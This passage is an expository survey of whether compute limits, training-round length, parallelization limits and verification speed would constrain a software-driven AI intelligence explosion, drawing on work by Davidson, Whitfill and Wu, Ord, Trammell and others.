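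At ρ = −1, the formula describes a project in which half the time goes to thinking and half to waiting for experiments. Even infinitely fast researchers would eliminate only the thinking time, so extra labour could at most double the project's speed.

The same thing happens at any negative ρ. As labour grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and research input approaches α^(1/ρ) × K, the upper limit with fixed compute. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means a σ below 1. The table shows how far research input rises when compute stays fixed. The columns for 10 and 10,000 times the labour are the author's calculations.

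| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 100 | no limit |

Erdil and Barnett's warning that an explosion would fizzle out relied on an estimate that σ is 0.7 in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that, with this ρ, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now. Economists' estimates of ρ for labour and capital range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum between roughly 2 and 100 times the current pace.

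Davidson treats *Y* as the speed of progress itself. If researchers also duplicate each other's work, the speed-up is smaller. With a λ of 0.6, a 32-fold rise in research input makes progress only eight times as fast. Progress would slow again near the ceiling, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research input stayed the same.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, derives what an explosion requires in each case. In the notation used here, the conditions are:

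| How well labour replaces compute | Condition for an explosion on fixed compute |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r is above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | r × (1 − α) is above 1 |
| σ below 1 | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu find the condition for an explosion when σ is below 1 fairly implausible, because it would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers.

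A σ of exactly 1 removes the ceiling but still makes an explosion much harder. If compute has a weight of two thirds, r must be above 3. Researchers can estimate that weight from budgets. A company that spends efficiently buys chips and hires people until an extra dollar on either brings the same progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that each input's share of spending then equals its weight. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending at OpenAI. Using the midpoint, they cut all their estimates of r to about a third of their original values, which puts every central estimate below 1.

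Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller correction for fixed compute, lowering their estimate from 4 to 3. Dividing 4 by three would have left about 1.3. They then multiplied the estimate by 9/16 and subtracted 0.5, which left about 1.2. By the author's calculation, those two steps would have left about 0.25 if they had divided by three first.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to measure σ at leading AI companies. They reasoned that if labour and compute can easily replace each other, a company will switch to whichever becomes cheaper. They therefore examined how the amount of research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute:

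ln(compute ÷ employees) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

| Quantity | Source or method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | headcounts from PitchBook | includes staff who do no research |
| Wages | financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites | most reliable for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years |
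| Price of compute | rental prices of chips, adjusted for performance | requires guesses about which chips each company used |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models | repeats the previous year's figure if a company released no major model |
| Research compute | one third of training compute | assumes the same ratio for every company and year |

Whitfill and Wu tried two models. In the baseline model, research needs a certain amount of raw compute. In the frontier-experiments model, it needs a certain number of experiments close in size to the largest AI models, so the compute it needs grows as those AI models get larger.

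The baseline model gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 by a simulation method. That would make labour a very good substitute for compute. The frontier-experiments model gave −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42 by the same two methods. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

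The results disagree because, relative to researchers' wages, a calculation became much cheaper while a frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on calculations as the price fell, which buyers do when one thing can replace another. The price of a full-size experiment rose because the largest models grew so fast. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as buyers do when they can't find a replacement.

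Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with fewer years, with DeepMind alone and with different measures of cost, and describe the results as similar throughout. The estimates from the frontier-experiments model did all stay far below 1, but the baseline estimates varied more. The baseline estimate fell to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Because 0.89 is below 1, even the baseline model can imply a ceiling, though with equal weights it would be about 325, by the author's calculation.

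The frontier-experiments model has a deeper problem. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute in every year, so the number of full-size experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed much. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### How companies divide their research compute

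The figure of one third came from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that final runs used only about a tenth of the company's research and development compute that year, so everything else used about nine times as much. The estimates of σ depend on changes over time, so a constant error in the ratio would not affect them, but a changing ratio would, and the real ratio probably did change.

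OpenAI's spending on this compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Yet GPT-5's final training run used less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5's. OpenAI could therefore do more experiments for each final run than before.

MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that smaller companies can't simply copy the leaders' discoveries. This spending pattern doesn't show how large the experiments have to be.

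Even less is known about how much compute automated researchers use. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of any company's research budget it takes up. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Without knowing the starting share, outsiders can't tell whether those models now take a noticeable amount of compute away from experiments.

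### Whether experiments must grow with the models

Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, but that may not help if experiments have to match the scale of the largest models. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute for research, and its largest training run takes 500, so it can run two full-size experiments. If its researchers double training efficiency, last year's model takes only 250 units to train, and the company can run four experiments on models of that ability. However, it will want to use all 500 units to train a better model. A full-size test of that model also takes 500 units, so the company can still run only two.

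If experiments on last year's model are good enough, fixed chips hardly matter. Each doubling of software efficiency provides twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments. In the production function, doubling both inputs always doubles the output:

Y(2K, 2L) = 2 × Y(K, L)

Research input then grows as fast as software quality, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. This holds at any value of σ, even if labour cannot replace compute at all.

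If experiments must be as large as the largest models, the efficiency gains cancel out and only the number of researchers grows. A σ below 1 then puts a ceiling on research input. Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model allows researchers to learn from smaller tests. If a test one thousandth the size of the largest model is as informative as a full-size one, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments, but that number then stays fixed. To avoid the ceiling, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller tests relative to the largest models.

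Davidson thinks they could. He also argues that if full-size experiments were essential, progress should already have slowed. Algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even as the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. That number fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips.

This is a strong argument against the claim that progress requires a constant number of full-size experiments worldwide. It is weaker as evidence about the leading companies, because they own a growing share of the chips. OpenAI's spending in 2024 and 2025 suggests that at least one leading company could afford more experiments per final training run than before. The number of researchers also grew quickly, and if labour can partly replace experiments, that growth could have hidden a shortage of them.

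### Davidson's other replies

Davidson does not think estimates from the rest of the economy apply to AI research. The estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or millions. They also cover only a short period after a change, and labour and capital seem to replace each other more easily over longer periods, perhaps because companies invent new ways of working that suit what they have. Automated researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades.

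The estimates also account for the number of workers but not their ability. According to Forethought, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. If that is right, better researchers alone could exceed the 5.7-fold ceiling implied by a ρ of −0.4. However, these are guesses, and the researchers may have underestimated how much a company's best people depend on having more compute than their colleagues.

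Davidson considers what unlimited labour could do with today's chips. It could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the code, and most of these options have no close equivalent in a factory. He finds it implausible that the maximum speed-up is below 10 and doubts that it is below 30. He also expects AI companies to have several routes to better systems, such as better scaffolding, and they need only one that uses little compute. He therefore concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

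He credits Ryan Greenblatt with a more extreme example, in which an unlimited number of AI researchers replace the computer entirely by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. The formula also gives absurd results for a world whose only computer is an abacus. It sets a ceiling on research that is proportional to compute, so at a ρ of −0.2 a world with a trillionth of today's compute could never do more than 32 trillionths of today's research, however many brilliant people lived there. Yet those people could work out a great deal with pen and paper.

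Both examples show that a constant negative ρ must fail at some point, but they give little information about where. A company with 10,000 times its current labour would still be very far from having unlimited labour.

The formula suggests that the difference between a ρ of −0.2 and 0 could matter quite soon in an explosion, though Davidson thinks it would matter little early on. Chan and colleagues estimate that there could be 20 million automated researchers, about 10,000 times the research staff of a leading company. That much labour would raise research input 100-fold at a ρ of 0, but only 15-fold at −0.2. Progress could still be extremely fast at first, but the difference would affect how long it lasted.

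Overall, he estimated a 10% to 40% chance of a software-driven explosion despite the limits on compute. He defined such an explosion as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in less than a year without new hardware. This is much more demanding than the initial acceleration that he and Houlden gave about a 60% chance. He published the estimate in a rough research note and called the numbers very tentative.

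### Algorithms that need scale

Growth in compute can also affect how useful an existing algorithm is. In an earlier study, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which changes produced this gain.

They began with a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs (an older type of network) to transformers, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have given 21.7, so studies that combine improvements measured one at a time can exaggerate their total effect. Including published estimates for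 better data and other changes they had not tested raised the total to about 76, which was still almost 300 times too small.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes to see whether the transformer's advantage depended on scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They also compared a modern transformer with one that lacked most of the improvements made since 2017. Both benefited almost equally from extra compute, so those later improvements seemed to be worth about the same at any size.

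Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to about 1.3 × 10²² calculations, the training compute expected in 2023 from the trend among notable models. The extrapolation gave the following gains.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Does the gain grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | yes |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | yes |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | no |
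| Total | about 3,360-fold | |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling equal weight. They account for about 72% of the full 22,000-fold gain, by the author's calculation. The remaining 6.5-fold gap could come from better data, small untested improvements, or errors in the extrapolation.

The study's main weakness is its extrapolation. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold gain depends on the trend among models of that size continuing to the much larger ones of 2023. The two changes still account for most of the reconstructed gain if the difference in trend is 25% larger or smaller. However, a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the difference, since researchers have spent far less effort learning how to scale LSTMs. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out later advances in reinforcement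 learning and reasoning.

If the finding is right, some of the apparently steady progress from new ideas came from giving an old idea more compute. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of transformers can seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all against an ordinary transformer. Gains of this kind would stop on fixed hardware, which is one reason to suspect that existing estimates of r are too high.

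Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the possible effect with two simple models, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute:

capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose *A* and *T* are both 10, so capability is 100 in either formula. If researchers raise *A* to 1,000 without adding compute, capability rises to 10,000 in the first formula. In the formula with the minimum, it stays at 100 because the better algorithms need a larger training run.

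They also reply that AI companies may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected to keep adding compute. If their compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work better at their existing scale, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A leading company would still have its largest existing clusters, so it could make full use of any new idea that worked at that scale.

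But the finding may also mean that good ideas are harder to recognise. An algorithm whose advantage appears only in large training runs may look unimpressive in a small test, or even worse than the existing method. A huge workforce limited to small tests might therefore discard an algorithm as important as the transformer.

### Models with more moving parts

Other researchers have tried to avoid a single fixed value of ρ. In Tadepalli's model, a σ below 1 does not rule out an explosion, because the ceiling rises as AI takes over more human tasks. Uncertainty about σ explains only about 2% of the uncertainty in his result. But the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which AI cannot supply the way it supplies labour.

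Cunningham and colleagues treat human labour, compute for experiments, compute for automated researchers, and data as separate inputs. They ask how much a 1% improvement in one part of the feedback loop between AI and research raises the next part, and multiply these effects around the loop. They doubt that anyone knows the right formula for combining people, AI systems and experiments, because it depends on how much extra intelligence helps. With their approach, a company only needs to measure how strongly better AI raises research output now, and it can repeat the measurement as a shortage of compute begins to weaken the effect.

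In their model, acceleration can also start and then stop. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step free, total costs fall only by half. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other step too.

Ho and Whitfill describe a model by the economist Phil Trammell that limits how much software can improve at once. In the usual equation, a sudden large increase in researchers produces almost immediate progress. Trammell instead treats existing software quality and research input as complements. Advances then have to build on one another, and extra researchers help less when software quality lags behind research input. This seems more realistic, but it adds another quantity that is hard to estimate.

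### The experiments nobody has run

Ho and Whitfill argue that better theory and more analysis of old data can only partly resolve the debate, and that experiments are now needed. They would like to test how much software progress comes from better data, how well algorithms from small training runs work in large ones, and how much researchers achieve when randomly assigned different amounts of compute.

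Researchers have done some of this work. Gundlach and colleagues compared algorithms at different scales but used only small models. Patel and Han compared datasets and network structures for pre-training, though only public ones.

A randomised trial would be the most direct way to estimate σ. A company could give some teams more researchers, others more compute, and others both, then compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned such trials. In September 2026, they and their co-authors still listed a trial among the data they wanted from AI companies. They noted that it would be expensive and suggested reducing the cost by using AI agents in place of human researchers.

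In the closest existing test, METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers also compete to train faster. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors continued to make gains at an estimated labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. This suggests that more work from current agents quickly becomes less useful. However, the agents' results came from a single run, and METR counted the cost of running the agents together with the cost of their experiments, so we can't tell from this test whether progress slowed for lack of compute or lack of good ideas.

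Testing whether small-scale results hold for the largest models would require a training run that only a few companies can afford. Cunningham and colleagues propose a much cheaper alternative, which is to have research managers at those companies estimate how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both.

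## How short one round of improvement can become

A company with all the researchers and chips it wanted would still need time to turn one AI system into the next. The generation time is how long one full round takes, from an AI system to the better successor it helped make. In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, the formula reaches infinity about two months after progress becomes ten times as fast. But a large training run can take three months or more, so a run that began when progress became ten times as fast would still have weeks left when the formula reached infinity. The formula treats improvement as continuous, with every small gain immediately adding to the research workforce, but in practice some gains arrive only at the end of a round.

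### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a simple intelligence explosion in which everything depends on the length of a round. Toby Ord retells it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals, and Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the work behind that trend. Each doubling would make those systems think twice as fast, so they would finish the next one in half the time. If the first doubling took two years, the total would be:

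2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In the model, the rounds never take more than four years in total, however many there are, so computers become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year.

Real chips would not follow this schedule. Each generation has taken more researchers and more money than the last, and manufacturers need time to start making a new design.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the speed does not have to double every time. The table shows the author's own calculations for three possibilities, assuming the first round takes two years.

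| Speed of the *n*th generation compared with the first | First four rounds, in years | Total for all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| doubles each time | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| *n*² times as fast | 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.13 | 3.3 years |
| *n* times as fast | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 | no limit |

The rounds in the last row also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit. The first two rounds are the same as in the top row, so someone who had seen only those two could not tell which schedule they were on.

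### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord wanted to know which kinds of growth end in a singularity. He started with continuous formulas, in which *A* measures the ability of AI systems.

As in Bostrom's formula, growth is exponential if dA/dt = A and reaches infinity at a finite date if dA/dt = A². Economists usually write these formulas with *A* raised to some power, and in that form any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date.

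Ord points out that a different formula falls in between:

dA/dt = A × log A

Here the growth rate is log *A*, so it doubles when *A* rises from 100 to 10,000 and doubles again when *A* reaches 100 million. The doublings come at equal intervals, so growth keeps speeding up, but *A* is finite on every date.

Something like this could happen if *A* were the number of automated researchers and each one's output rose with the logarithm of *A* because they learned a little from one another. Ord concedes that the conditions are narrow. The formula would no longer hold if the researchers duplicated some of each other's work or if ideas got harder to find.

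The distinction between super-exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite still matters for anyone watching for an explosion. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the growth is super-exponential, but the measure never becomes infinite.

### When progress comes in rounds

Sound from a loudspeaker can feed back through a microphone and get louder on each pass. If the microphone is 30 metres away, each pass takes about a tenth of a second, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are so short that a continuous formula describes the rise well enough. In AI research, a step may last for months, so a continuous formula may be less accurate.

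Steps of a fixed length make a singularity impossible. To see why, take the explosive formula A² and apply it once per round, so that each round adds A² to *A*. Starting from 2, the author's own calculation gives:

2 → 6 → 42 → 1,806 → 3,263,442

The continuous formula reaches infinity halfway through the first round. The version with rounds grows extremely fast but is still finite at any date, because only a finite number of rounds fit before then and each adds a finite amount. This would remain true with a faster formula or with rounds of varying length, as long as no round was shorter than some fixed minimum.

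Ord turns this into a theorem for rounds of any length. Growth is singular exactly when both of these conditions hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and their finite gains cannot add up to infinity. If the second fails, there is some level that *A* never passes, however many rounds there are. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and because their combined gains have no upper limit, *A* passes every finite level before then.

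Neither condition can make up for the other. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each round multiplies *A* by 2 to the power of *A*. This does not produce a singularity, because the total time has no limit. In another example, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. This does produce a singularity, because the slightly larger exponent makes the total time finite.

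However, we can infer little from a singularity about how quickly anything would happen in practice. Suppose the first round takes a year in both examples and *A* starts at 1. By the author's own calculation, *A* reaches a number more than 600 digits long in just over two years in the example without a singularity, while the singularity in the other example is about a century away.

The choice of measure matters too. If AI systems became perfectly reliable at some kind of task, the average time between their mistakes would rise to infinity, but their success rate would only reach 100%. Ord warns that METR's measure of the longest tasks AI can complete could also go to infinity, even if AI still lacked creativity or could not keep learning on the job.

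### What a minimum round length allows

Ord thinks rounds are very unlikely to become arbitrarily short. A minimum length would rule out a singularity but still permit very fast progress. In the author's own example, rounds cannot fall below one month and each doubles software quality. Twelve doublings a year would multiply software quality by about 4,000. The table extends this calculation to other minimum lengths. The last column shows how much each round would have to improve software to meet Davidson's demanding definition of a software-driven explosion, a 100,000-fold gain in less than a year.

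| Shortest possible round | Rounds in a year | Yearly gain if each round doubles software quality | Gain per round needed for 100,000-fold in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 16-fold | 18-fold |
| 1 month | 12 | about 4,000-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 1 week | 52 | about 4.5 × 10¹⁵-fold | 1.25-fold |

Software would almost certainly approach its limits long before the end of the year if each round of improvement took a week. Rounds of three months would each have to produce an enormous advance to meet Davidson's definition of an explosion.

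Ord suggests that a minimum round length would divide an explosion into phases:

1. People do the research, and progress is roughly exponential.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate.
4. AI approaches the limits of what is possible, and progress levels off.

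The third phase is exponential only if every round multiplies *A* by the same factor. If r stayed above 1, a growing workforce would achieve more in each round, and growth would keep accelerating even though the rounds had stopped getting shorter. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth would be linear.

### How long rounds take now

Rounds of improvement in AI development vary widely in length. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving pretraining takes months, and changing a model's scaffolding takes seconds.

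Pretraining is the slowest of these in a loop that depends on software alone, and so far it has been taking longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected this growth to stop around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months, because longer runs would make little economic sense.

One reason not to train for longer is that a company largely commits itself to a method when the run begins. The author's own calculation shows how this affects the best length. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a certain date, its number of chips is fixed, and training efficiency doubles every *d* months. A run of *T* months provides more computing time as *T* rises, but it also has to start earlier, with less efficient methods:

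effective compute = T × 2^(−T/d), multiplied by a constant

The result is highest when the length of the run, *T*, is about 1.44 times the efficiency doubling time, *d*. If efficiency doubles every six months, the best run lasts 8.7 months, close to Epoch AI's limit. If efficiency doubled every month, the best run would last about six weeks. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to shorten their runs as software progress sped up.

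After pretraining, developers refine the model in post-training, which has traditionally been much shorter. Forethought noted in 2025 that post-training was growing longer and becoming more important for new abilities, so it may not stay short. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long both stages take, which would show outsiders whether rounds were getting shorter.

### Whether better software can shorten training

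If every new generation of AI needs months of training, automated researchers could find improvements much faster than a company could use them. Eth and Davidson replied to this objection in their Forethought report that efficiency gains can also shorten training. Suppose training takes two months and researchers make it 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of 10 to train a more capable model and the remaining factor of 3 to finish the run in 20 days. If each run were somewhat faster than the last, they argued, training time could eventually approach zero.

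Ord's theorem implies that this is not quite enough for a singularity, because the runs would also have to shrink quickly enough. But the difference would hardly matter in practice. If runs lasted two months, then one month, then two thirds of a month and so on, there would be no singularity, yet more than 200 of them would fit into the first year, by the author's calculation. The reply's weaker point is its assumption that runs can keep getting shorter at all.

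Davidson estimated the delay from retraining in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he called a rough research note. His best guess was that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, the company would also have to halve its training time, which would take a sixth doubling, so the acceleration would take about 20% longer.

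The extra doubling for retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software quality. Retraining raises that to about 3.6, an increase of almost 40% by the author's calculation. If one doubling were enough without retraining, the number would rise to two, an increase of 100%.

Davidson also built a simple simulation that begins when AI research is fully automated, with software progress already about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months software quality takes to reach infinity.

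| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First training run lasts 30 days | First training run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

These delays are much larger than 20% because the simulation starts with long training runs. The other estimate assumes that companies shortened their runs as AI gradually took over the research. Retraining would therefore be a bigger obstacle if full automation arrived suddenly. Retraining would also take up a larger share of each round if AI sped up the search for better methods before it shortened training.

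In the simulation, part of the delay from retraining comes from dividing the chips rather than from waiting, because only half of the compute goes to finding better algorithms, compared with all of it when there is no retraining. The simulation may understate the delay in another way, because it assumes the company keeps training the same model continuously, and starting from scratch each time could take longer. It also has no minimum training time, which is why software quality can reach infinity at all.

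Davidson's 20% figure assumes that halving the compute a run needs also halves its duration. This may not hold, because parts of a training run have to happen in order. If better software lets a model learn in fewer steps, the run gets shorter, but if the number of steps stays the same, each step still can't start until the previous one finishes.

### Improving a model without retraining it

A company can avoid this wait by improving the model it already has. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Davidson and others argued that AI abilities can improve significantly without expensive retraining. Developers can change the instructions a model receives, give it tools, improve its scaffolding or fine-tune it.

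Forethought cites an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally about as much as a hundredfold increase. At Forethought's assumed pace of one doubling every six months, a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of ordinary software progress, by the author's calculation.

But those gains applied to particular kinds of task, and many can happen only once. For example, a developer who has already got a model to reason step by step cannot get the same benefit by asking again. For this reason, Ord doubts that very short rounds could sustain an explosion. An AI agent might make some progress by repeatedly redesigning its own scaffolding, but he expects it to stall quickly unless the underlying model also improves.

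Gains in inference efficiency also need no retraining, and a company can use them almost immediately to run more copies of its AI researchers. Their number could grow in short rounds while their ability improved in longer ones. How much this would help depends on whether AI research is limited more by the number of researchers or by their ability.

As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues had found no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold back an intelligence explosion.

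### Research that has to happen in order

Extra researchers cannot always shorten a round, even when they have all the chips they need. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it within ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and each attempt depends on the results of the last.

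The standard growth model has no such limit. Trammell, who works at Epoch AI, therefore adds an input called "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let people or AI systems divide up research, work on it at the same time and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, either researchers or parallelization technology limits progress, whichever is scarcer.

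The outcome then depends on how quickly that technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard model's prediction still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

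In Trammell's model, an explosion therefore still requires an r above 1, but that is no longer enough.

Trammell identifies two limits on parallel work in AI research. One is that many calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or other technical advances to finish each one sooner. It also couldn't skip the sequence by testing every possible version of a model at once. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far too many to store, let alone test.

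The other limit is coordination. A million automated researchers are useful only if they can find different things to work on, which is hard for copies of one model. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. Copies also share results more easily than people do, so automation could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. After that, further gains would require more research, which would face the same limits.

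Trammell still thinks automated research would probably cause a technological explosion. His argument shows that parallel work must have some limit, but not that companies would soon reach it. He believes a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than any difficulty in using them all at once. If so, historical growth rates may not help much in estimating the limit.

He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Researchers could then see how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. METR's test on NanoGPT measured progress against money spent, so it does not show either of these things.

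## What AI systems can learn without physical experiments

Each new model needs something to learn from, however short a round of improvement becomes. For years, developers relied mainly on text that people had written. Chan and colleagues note that more recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from models that learn from their own attempts. If this method worked in every field, AI systems could keep learning inside a data centre with little help from laboratories or human experts.

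### How a model learns from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works in a cycle:

1. The model attempts a problem many times. Its attempts differ because it chooses each word partly at random.
2. A program checks every answer.
3. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely.
4. The improved model gets harder problems, and the cycle starts again.

A model that solves a problem in 2 of 10 attempts cannot reliably tell which 2 are correct without the check. If all 10 attempts fail, the model has almost nothing to learn from, so developers need problems it can solve some of the time. According to Transformer, a model can itself produce a large supply of mathematics problems, and developers can train on the ones that pass a check.

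The check has to be reliable, especially on hard problems. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, and the check passes every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. If 500 answers are correct, only 25 wrong ones get through. If just 10 are correct, about 50 wrong ones get through, so about five in six of the answers the model learns from are wrong.

Each check also has to be quick. A thousand computers can check a million attempts in about 17 minutes if each check takes a second, but a thousand laboratory benches would need about 19 years if each check is a week-long experiment.

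### Learning from rules alone

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from only the rules. For any position, its neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search then looked several moves ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. AlphaZero used this search to play against itself, then trained the network to predict the search's moves and each game's winner. The improved network made later searches stronger.

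AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, but it needed far more practice than any human player. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after about four hours of training and played some 44 million games in its full nine hours. A person who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. As with AlphaGo Zero, the game's exact rules made this practice easy to generate in software.

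### How fields differ

Few fields have rules as exact as those of chess. The table gives rough times for a single check in several of them.

| Field | Usual check | Time for one check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | the rules | a fraction of a second | nothing |
| Mathematics | proof-checking software | seconds to a day | whether the theorem is the one people meant |
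| Programming | automated tests | seconds to minutes | whether the code is useful and easy to maintain |
| AI research | training a model and measuring it | minutes to months | whether the result holds in a larger model |
| Protein design | a laboratory test | days to weeks | whether the protein works in a patient |
| Robotics | a trial with a real robot | as long as the task takes | how the robot copes in unfamiliar places |
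| Medicine | a clinical trial | months to years | rare or late side effects |

AI research is in the middle, because its most informative checks are slow and use a lot of compute.

### Mathematics and programming

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with Claude. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) says that it ran to about 17 million lines and that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified it the next day. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

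People still have work to do after a proof passes a computer check. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but not that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. Two independent tools therefore compared the statement with the standard version in Lean's mathematical library. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims to have proved a broader one. No human fully understands the proof yet, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize.

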